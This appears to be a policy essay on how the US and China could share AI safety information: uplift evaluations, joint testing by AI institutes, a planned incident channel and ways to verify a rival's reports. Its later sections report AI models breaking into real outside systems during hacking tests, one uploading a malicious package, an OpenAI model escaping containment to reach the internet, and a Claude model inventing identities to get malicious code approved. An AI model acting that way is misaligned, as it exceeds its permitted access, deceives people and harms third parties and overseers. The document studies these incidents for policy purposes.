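Washington could also reveal that the model had crossed the threshold. Beijing could then test Chinese models of similar ability, ask DNA synthesis companies to check their customers more carefully, and delay the release of any model weights that seemed risky. Beijing would not learn how the company built the American model or which steps of the task the model had helped with.

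The next level is the score. An uplift of 30 points sounds well above the threshold, but with so few students the true figure could be quite different. The standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the result, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.117

or 11.7 points. The usual 95 per cent range extends about twice that far in each direction, from 7 to 53 points, so the true uplift might be below 20. If each group had 300 students and the same success rates, the range would be 23 to 37, and the company could be confident that the model had crossed the threshold.

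Beijing can therefore judge from a score how firm the verdict is, and could judge from a series of scores how fast the danger is growing. Scores also make it easier to compare the two countries' models, which Washington may not want. Such comparisons do appear in public. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 (figures from a Chinese translation on the site Huxiu). A reader who does not know the questions can tell that the model beat the human average, but not how close it would bring anyone to a weapon.

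At the last level, Washington shares the questions and the full method. Beijing could repeat the test on its own models, which would probably convince it more than any American statement. But it would also have a training target and perhaps some dangerous knowledge, and criminals might get both if the material leaked. The general method is less sensitive than the specific tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, has published draft guidance on uplift studies and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

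Sharing the verdict gives most of the safety value with the least downside, as long as both governments know the threshold and the type of test. Without that information, a verdict is like a pressure reading without its unit. Washington should also say how certain the verdict is. In this example it would say "probably above the threshold", though in practice companies have often been able to say only that they could not rule the danger out. Beijing can act on such a statement without the score.

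The Frontier Model Forum would go further and usually publish the main results, including scores and overall levels of risk. It is mainly worried about criminals and terrorists, who gain little from a score. A rival state could also use the score to see who is ahead, which is a reason to share only the verdict.

The Forum makes an exception when publishing a result would be dangerous. If the model in the example were open to anyone, announcing that it had crossed the threshold would tell terrorists which model to use. It would be safer for governments to share that result privately. But when a company says that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some of the Forum's experts want more detail, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. A rival would want that detail even more, because the company may be making the claim so that it can release the model.

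### What the testing institutes already share

Ten testing bodies already share evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. Britain became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

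The network has run three joint tests. A trial in November 2024 used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, a testing package unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In February 2025, the members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders.

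The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. In one, Singapore led a test of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Members wrote tasks, translated them and checked the results in their own languages. The two agents behaved safely in only about 40 per cent of the English tasks, and the better one reached 57 per cent in its best language. The highest rate in an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversation, was about 99 per cent. The exercises used different models and subjects, so the comparison only weakly suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

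Two other AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked those judgements. One model disagreed with the people in 23 per cent of cases and the other in 28 per cent, mostly because the models were too lenient. A government that received only the models' scores would therefore think the agents safer than they were.

Britain led the other part, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union gave the same two open-weight models the same public tests, then changed one setting at a time. One model did worse at a higher temperature, which makes answers more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no further successes. In 13 to 40 per cent of the failed tasks, the models ran into faults in the simulated computers, so their scores may have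 been too low.

These details matter because two governments could give the same model the same test and get different scores. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in early July 2026, and CAISI and UK AISI jointly scored it at 24 per cent later that month. Nineteenth-century meteorologists had the same problem when they read their instruments at different hours. The network's guide for evaluators, completed in time for a July meeting in Seoul, is an early attempt at common practice in choosing tests, setting them up and analysing the results.

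Very little in the exercise on agents would have been risky to share with China. The tests were public, the organisers hid the models' names, and anyone in Beijing can read the results. Mandarin was one of the nine languages, so Chinese testers could have helped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends starting international work in much this way, by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations before trying to make all results comparable.

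But even friendly institutes hold some things back. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the two institutes should tell the rest of the network and argues that they need to review the answer as circumstances change. The United States belongs to the network, but the published accounts of the exercises on languages and agents do not list it as a participant. Membership would not guarantee that China took part either.

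### The International AI Safety Report

Chinese and American experts work together on the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. It reviews published research on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Bucknall and colleagues describe the interim edition of May 2024 as a joint effort by 30 countries, including China and the United States. The report's writers have included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University.

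According to the *Singapore Consensus*, 29 governments back the 2026 edition. They include China but not the United States, although American researchers helped write that edition. Scientists from both blocs can therefore agree on a summary of the evidence even when one of the governments does not endorse it.

The report works as an exchange because it uses mostly public evidence, so no state has to reveal a test or a secret result. It is also slow. Like the data centres of the International Geophysical Year, it helps researchers understand what has happened, but it would be little use to a government that needed to know this week whether a new model was dangerous.

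### What Chinese developers publish

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds models, published tests of Chinese and American models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. For each danger, it set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for an unacceptable level. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory publicly reported whether models had crossed a threshold, much as in the example above. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the US State Department, therefore goes too far in saying that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish much about them.

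Chinese companies have also begun to disclose more. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). One observer told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this was apparently the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. In October, Moonshot described how it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

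The criticism still has some basis. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it published scores for coding but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had to measure these itself.

### Testing a rival's model without permission

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 itself because the model is open-weight. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on servers it rented. To check its setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai had no part in the test and could not see the questions.

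Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. The report on GLM-5.2 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from working on exploits in any of the ten tasks CAISI used to check this. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI published the rates but kept the biology questions private. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how much the model would help someone.

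Such reports could help Beijing too, since a Chinese regulator can read about weaknesses that a company may not have mentioned. But the US government also uses them to compete. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and its official duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether its next report was meant to warn about risks or to promote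 American AI.

Politics can also delay a report. The Just Security article gives a first-hand account of how CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A weather observation that late would be useless to a forecaster, and by then anyone who wanted R1 could have downloaded it.

Chinese testers can examine American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, in the same way. But the strongest American models are closed, while China's leading ones are mostly open, so Washington can learn much more about Chinese models than Beijing can about American ones. An outsider can sometimes test a closed model by sending it questions over the internet, but the company can watch the test or refuse access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

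Downloading weights also has limits for the Americans, who cannot test a Chinese model this way before its release. A warning would be most useful before release, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights came out, but the way the model was hosted restricted them to a few tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

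Having the weights doesn't reveal everything about a model either. CAISI warns that the version Z.ai runs for its own customers might give different results, especially on safeguards. Users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. CAISI did not test such a model, so a determined person may be able to get more from GLM-5.2 than CAISI did. A foreign tester who does not know the best way to prompt a model may also underestimate it. CAISI would have reported lower scores in mathematics without Z.ai's prompt.

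So neither government has much reason to ask the other for results on models it can download and test itself. Each would gain most from results on closed or unreleased models. During Z.ai's two-week delay, for example, Chinese testers could have sent Washington their findings before the weights were released. American companies could send Beijing similar findings on their closed models without giving it access to them. But closed and unreleased models are also the ones that companies guard most closely and that a rival would find hardest to retest.

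## Incident notices and the channel between Washington and Beijing

Incident notices are the only AI safety information that the American and Chinese governments have agreed to send each other through a dedicated line. A notice is useful only if it arrives in time to act on and the official who opens it understands it. By early December 2026, the two governments had published no rules to ensure either condition.

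### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes these first steps.

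The eight weeks passed without talks. In late July, Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry had made no public comment since confirming the agreement. Meanwhile, Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's strongest models.

The two sides finally met in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, alongside trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the meetings, and on 20 September American officials announced plans for one.

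*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. Late that night, the White House published its list of results, which showed that the presidents had agreed to the channel.

Some websites date the agreement earlier, to an accord in February 2026 or a framework adopted in Geneva in June. Neither government has announced either one, and other reports contradict both stories. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the September talks as the first official ones devoted to AI alone since Trump returned to office. CCTV reported that China's commerce ministry also called them the two sides' first dialogue on AI. The ministry can only have meant the first under Trump, because American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The story of a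 June framework may be a garbled account of that meeting.

### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published its account of the September agreement in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording as the ministry. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

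| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" (super intelligence) | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |

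The texts match so closely that the negotiators probably drafted them together. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the usual word. The difference would matter only if an American official later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident". That seems unlikely, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

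Both texts describe the AI channel as still to be set up, and neither gives a date or even a loose deadline for it. By contrast, the Chinese list says the two armed forces are to conclude a planned memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### The November talks

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstanding and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. But he warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

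The speech also hinted at who would have to send a notice. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. That works well for a closed model, which its maker runs, but less well for an open-weight one. If a start-up in California downloads a Kimi model and builds an agent that runs out of control, the model is Chinese but the operator is American, and Washington will probably hear of the accident before Beijing does. A rule based on who operates the system would be easier to follow than one based on who made the model.

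Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to Xinhua's Russian-language account, Xi called for more contact and coordination on AI to prevent risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

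There is no public sign that the dialogue's November round was held. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, the caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still gave November as the date of the next round. By 5 December, neither government had announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have met quietly or decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

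### What the two governments have not settled

In September, Berkowitz pointed out that the public statements don't specify which incidents would justify a notice or what a notice would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the statements also didn't reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

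Lack of time is part of the explanation. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the September talks had been too rushed for details, which the two sides would take up in November. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, then listed what they needed to decide: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if a government failed to report. This list is the nearest thing to a clear public agenda from China for the dialogue. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a university institute in Beijing, have complained that China has not set one out and so lets Washington shape the dialogue.

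A penalty for not reporting could cause trouble, because it gives a government a reason to define an incident as narrowly as possible and would lead each side to look for the other's omissions. Without any penalty, however, a government can agree to the channel and never use it. A modest compromise would be to require replies but not notices. The recipient of a message would have to confirm within an hour that a person had read it, but would not have to comment on it. Otherwise, an American official whose warning got no answer would not know whether Chinese officials had ignored it or the line had failed.

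Staffing the channel is hard because the two sides' earlier delegations did not match. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the mismatch to different aims. Washington wanted to manage specific risks, while Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. The Treasury, which has led for the United States in 2026, knows its Chinese counterparts well from the trade talks but has little reason to keep AI engineers on duty at night.

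### The IAPS proposal

Karson and Koh published their proposal between the Beijing and Washington summits, when the two governments had not even agreed to create a channel. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". A model whose performance slowly declines would not count, because it does not require an urgent response.

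The proposed channel would be narrow and voluntary. It would carry technical facts about incidents that threaten both countries, such as a malfunction, a loss of control, a theft of model weights by criminals or an accident that spreads across borders. Neither government would take on an enforceable duty, which should make it easier for both to join. The channel would not handle clearly hostile acts by a state, and neither side would use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

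The rule against blame can sensibly forbid accusations against the receiver, but it can't forbid a government from admitting that a problem started on its own side. In the earlier example of the Shanghai company's agent in an Ohio hospital, a Chinese notice would be useful only if it attributed the intrusion to the Chinese side.

Karson and Koh would also put civilian agencies in charge, since governments are quick to break off military contacts when relations worsen. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with technical help from CAISI (now CAISSI), and that the foreign ministry run the Chinese side with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Since CAISSI also publishes assessments of Chinese models, a Chinese official might worry that a frank notice about a faulty model would appear in its next report. The State Department could reduce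 this worry by keeping the notices itself and asking CAISSI's engineers only for advice.

Routine use may be the proposal's most important feature. Regular messages outside emergencies would keep the line working and let the people at each end get to know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy likewise write that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis.

One objection is that China may demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither government can use the channel to extract concessions if both want it about equally, and they see signs that both increasingly do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both countries. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of the danger of "technological loss of control".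 The delay after May counts somewhat against their optimism, since governments that badly wanted a channel would probably have started work sooner.

### The hotline record

The two countries already have emergency lines, but Karson and Koh write that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered in two past crises. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. Washington called it a mistake. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island.

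The two defence ministries later set up a line of their own, the Defense Telephone Link. China left it unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled other military talks over Pelosi's visit and let the line become unusable as part of the same protest.

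The balloon is the most troubling case for an AI incident channel. Beijing said it was a civilian research craft, used mainly for meteorology, that the wind had blown off course. Washington believed it was a spy balloon. An incident notice is meant to give an innocent explanation of an alarming event, yet Beijing did not use the line to give the one it had. Perhaps that explanation was false. But in 1999 Washington had an explanation to give, and that call failed too.

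Civilian control probably would not have saved these lines either. The hotline that failed in 1999 and 2001 connected national leaders, not generals. The problem seems to have been the call itself, because a leader who picks up has to respond on the spot, perhaps before officials have agreed on what happened, and answering may look like forgiveness. Beijing could read a written notice and pass it to its engineers without having to reply immediately, and still stay angry in public. The record is therefore a good reason to build a channel for messages instead of calls, though it doesn't show that China would send any.

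Speed is another problem, because a call on the defence line needs 48 hours' notice. In that time, a human expert could complete the simulated attack from the Kimi K3 test twice. AI agents can work faster than a person, and many can work at once.

### What each government would know

A government can give notice only of incidents it knows about. Many AI incidents start inside companies, so the notices it can give depend largely on what the law requires those companies to report.

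In the United States, the main rules are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar reporting triggers and a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a computer network there.

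| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm |
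| China | Network incidents above a set size, such as a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan or a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others |

The Chinese measures could miss the case for which the channel exists, even though they have the shortest deadlines and, on paper, Beijing would hear first by days. They concern harm to networks, whatever the cause, and a company reports incidents that affect its own operations. The company in Shanghai whose agent broke into the hospital in Ohio might find nothing wrong with its own network and conclude that it had nothing to report.

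The American rules mention AI directly but set a high threshold for harm. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An AI agent that enters several companies' computers and injures nobody would usually fall well below that threshold. Reports go to the state's emergency office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. An American duty officer who relied on these laws could learn of an accident two weeks late or not at all.

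Karson and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that building it before opening a channel would take too long. They are probably right that a channel is worth having in the meantime. Even a government that knows little can reply to a question, or confirm that it did not order an attack. But it could not promise to send every notice within a day, because it cannot make companies report incidents to it in time.

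### A sample notice

In 2026 companies disclosed several incidents that show what a notice might contain. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers download ready-made code. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

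A harmful package in a public repository endangers programmers in every country. The table shows how Washington could have told Beijing about it. The entries follow the public account, and the last column lists what a rival would learn.

| Field | Entry | What Beijing would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Name and number of the American duty officer | Whom to ask |
| Event | An AI agent entered outside systems during a security test | Little, since companies publish the fact that they run such tests |
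| Responsibility | A private American company ran the test; the government did not order the intrusion | Washington's position, which the notice does not prove |
| Time | When the agent got out and when the company noticed | How well the company watches its models |
| Cause | A wrong setting gave the test access to the internet | A mistake to look for in its own laboratories, and in American ones |
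| Effect | The agent uploaded a malicious package; name and version attached | Which code to block and remove |
| Status | Whether the test has stopped and whether the package is still available | How urgent the problem is |
| Request | Search for copies and report any that have run | Nothing of use to an attacker |
| Next message | Within 24 hours | When to expect more |

The notice leaves out the model's name, its instructions, the victims and how the model broke in. None of these would help a Chinese programmer remove the package. An attacker could use the method, and a competitor could learn what the company was working on from the name of an unreleased model.

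The package's name is the most useful entry for defence, but sharing it carries some risk. While the package is still online, anyone who knows the name can find a working sample of harmful code written by one of the best American models. If the repository can remove the package within an hour or two, it would be safer to wait for that and send the name straight afterwards.

The times in the notice could help a spy. If a company took three weeks to notice that its agent had escaped, the spy could guess that an intruder might also go unseen for that long. Washington could round the figures, or give only the period in which someone might have downloaded the package. With these precautions, the notice easily passes the test for telling a rival about a flaw, because Beijing could do little harm with it, the secret is worth little, and anyone in China who removes the package is safer.

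The remaining drawback is embarrassment. American officials would give a rival proof that an American company had lost control of its product, and Chinese newspapers might print it. The embarrassment was small in Anthropic's case because the company published the incidents itself. It would be greater for a company that hoped to keep an accident quiet, and such a company is also less likely to tell its own government.

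A notice would have been useful mainly between the discovery of an incident and its publication. Once Anthropic had described the incident publicly, Beijing could read about it, and a notice could add only a contact and Washington's word that it had not ordered the intrusion. Whether Beijing should believe that word, and what it should infer if no notice comes, are questions of verification.

### OpenAI's containment failure

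OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. American officials announced their plans for the incident channel on the day the pause began. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it now trains its frontier models with no live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

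Whether this event would have called for a notice depends on the definition used. Under Karson and Koh's, it would not, because the public account mentions no danger to life or property that required a large-scale response. It probably would not have triggered a report under California's law either, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. 玉渊谭天 wants both governments to be told immediately whenever a model gets out of control or escapes, and that standard would very likely have required a notice. Bessent's phrase, "serious incidents", could support either answer. If the channel had been open at the time, the two governments might well have disagreed about whether the event required a notice.

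On the known facts, an urgent notice would have done little good, because Beijing had nothing to repair and nobody to warn. It would have learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to get past some of its barriers, an idea that can itself be hazardous. A notice would have been more useful if the model had copied itself to a server abroad or entered another company's network, because someone outside OpenAI could have helped stop it.

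However, the strict threshold could leave the channel unused. Besides Anthropic's four cases, ChinaTechNews mentions an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government portal in June, and a Claude model that invented identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Tsinghua CISS cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into systems belonging to Hugging Face. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed their models entered real companies' systems during tests. With OpenAI's failure in September, that makes about ten events in 2026. From the public accounts, none clearly required an urgent large-scale response. A channel with Karson and Koh's threshold might therefore have carried no emergency notice all year, and the line that failed in 1999 was also one that nobody used.

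The earlier weather-exchange game gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a country values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. If the two sides exchange notices ten times a year, the weight on the next round is 0.9 to the power of 0.1, or about 0.99, enough to sustain sharing in eight of the nine cases in the earlier table. If a serious incident happens only every five years, the weight is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, enough to sustain sharing in three. Real incidents, however, come at irregular times, and one side may have many more of them than the other.

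Separating urgent notices from routine ones would be better than lowering the threshold for urgent ones, which would make the line busier but fill it with alarms that need no action. An incident that could spread to the other country would call for a message within a day. Near misses such as OpenAI's could go in a monthly list, described in general terms, after the company had fixed the fault. In a month without any near misses, each side would report that, just as a weather station reports clear skies as well as storms. The duty officers would then know that the line worked and who was at the other end, and they would notice a missing report within weeks.

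## Whether a rival's information can be checked

A forecaster in Washington can use a pressure reading from Siberia without trusting the people who sent it, because she can check it against neighbouring stations, satellites and the forecast. A government that receives AI safety information from a rival has much less to check it against.

### How forecasters catch a false reading

Forecasting centres check readings by computer before they use them. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation*, the technical manual of the European centre's forecasting system, describes the standard check. The program works out from the latest short-range forecast what a station ought to have measured, then compares this with what the station reported. Neither figure is exact, so a small gap is normal. Let σo be the expected error of the reading and σb the expected error of the forecast. If the two errors are unrelated, the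 gap has a standard deviation, or typical size, of √(σo² + σb²). The program flags the reading if

gap > *k* × √(σo² + σb²)

ECMWF classes a surface pressure reading as only "probably correct" if it is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the forecast, "probably incorrect" if it is more than 5, and "incorrect" if it is more than 6. For temperature and wind, the limits are 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose that the forecast for a Siberian station is 1008 hectopascals, with an expected error of 1, and that the station reports 1002, with an expected error of 0.5. The gap is 6 and its standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, so the reading is 5.4 standard deviations from the forecast. The program would mark it "probably incorrect". It always rejects readings at the next level, which here would require a gap of more than 6.7 hectopascals.

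The flag does not show why the reading differs from the forecast. Someone may have falsified the reading, the barometer may have broken, or the forecast may have missed a storm. Neighbouring stations and satellite images help to identify the cause, because a real storm would also lower the pressure a hundred kilometres away and its clouds would appear in the images. To fake a storm convincingly, a government would have to falsify many readings consistently, including some from other countries.

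A single small lie is harder to catch. A reading that is 2 hectopascals too low is less than two standard deviations out, so the program would accept it. But each month ECMWF also lists the stations whose reports have been unusually noisy or biased, and stops using them. Random errors mostly cancel out over a month of four readings a day. If they are independent, the average gap for an honest station should typically be within about 0.1 hectopascals of zero, so a constant lie of 2 hectopascals would be obvious. Small, occasional lies could still go undetected, but they would do little damage to a forecast.

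The Soviet Union shared readings from some northern stations without saying where they were. As Edwards recounts, the US Air Force's weather service used the same kind of comparison to work out the probable locations, testing where the readings best fitted several months of weather maps. It also had its own observations from aircraft and from bases in Germany, Japan and the Arctic, in case a war cut off the civilian data.

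### What silence means

An accident in one AI laboratory has no physical link to conditions in the laboratory next door. If an AI agent from Shanghai breaks into a hospital in Ohio, American officials can at least compare a Chinese notice with the hospital's records. If the hospital is in Wuhan, they may have only the notice, or no notice.

Nuclear tests are easier to detect from outside than AI incidents, which have no international monitoring network. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the network for nuclear tests, about 300 stations that pick up the sound waves and airborne particles from an explosion, so analysts can locate a test that nobody announced.

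A government could still try to learn something from how often its rival reports. Suppose a country has four serious incidents a year on average, and they happen independently. If it reports every incident, the chance that it reports none in a given year is e⁻⁴, or 1.8 per cent. If it hides half of them at random, it reports two a year on average, and the chance rises to e⁻², or 13.5 per cent.

A silent year is thus about seven times as likely from the country that hides half, so it should arouse some suspicion. But it is a weak test, because the dishonest country would be silent in only about one year in seven. The receiver can learn very little from a year with exactly two notices, since the dishonest country would send two in 27 per cent of years and an honest country would do so in 15 per cent.

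Waiting longer helps in principle. Over five years, the honest country should send about 20 notices, and it has only about a 1 per cent chance of sending ten or fewer. But this assumes that the rate of incidents stays constant, which is hard to believe of AI.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the true rate of incidents. If Washington thought Chinese laboratories were equally likely to average four serious incidents a year or one every two years, it would expect an honest China to report none in 31 per cent of years, and a China that hid half its incidents to report none in 46 per cent. A year without reports would then be only one and a half times as likely from the dishonest reporter. Incidents may also cluster. If the four incidents a year came as two pairs, perhaps because each faulty model escaped twice, an honest country would report none in 13.5 per cent of years, the same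 share as the country in the first example that hid half.

The ten or so events of 2026 counted in the previous section all involved American models. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents or may have disclosed fewer, and the count does not show which. A monthly report that nothing had happened would not show this either, since a government hiding an accident could send the same report.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to exaggerate

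A company may hide an accident to avoid losing customers or facing new regulation, and a government may hide one from a rival to avoid looking weak. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard" (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). An army whose AI system had failed in an exercise would have the same motive for secrecy.

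A government can also gain by inventing or exaggerating a danger. If Beijing warned that a certain training method made models uncontrollable, American companies might stop using it while Chinese companies carried on. A government could send dozens of trivial notices to look open and make the one serious notice easier to overlook. It could report a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Or it might warn that its new model can break into anything simply to look strong. In the 1950s, Edwards writes, Soviet propaganda convincingly portrayed the country's armed forces as improving fast, and from 1956 the United States relied largely on secret U-2 flights to find out what the Soviet Union really had.

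Because these motives can lead the sender either to understate or to exaggerate an accident, the receiver cannot correct for them with a simple rule, such as assuming that every accident was worse than the notice says.

### Ways to check a claim about AI

| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Maturity in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published test | That a model has the ability it shows in the test | The model itself, or its answers | Testing institutes use it regularly |
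| An audit with a mathematical proof | That a stated result came from a particular model and test | Little beyond the result | Research |
| Testing in a protected computing environment | The score, if both sides trust the equipment | The score | Early trials |
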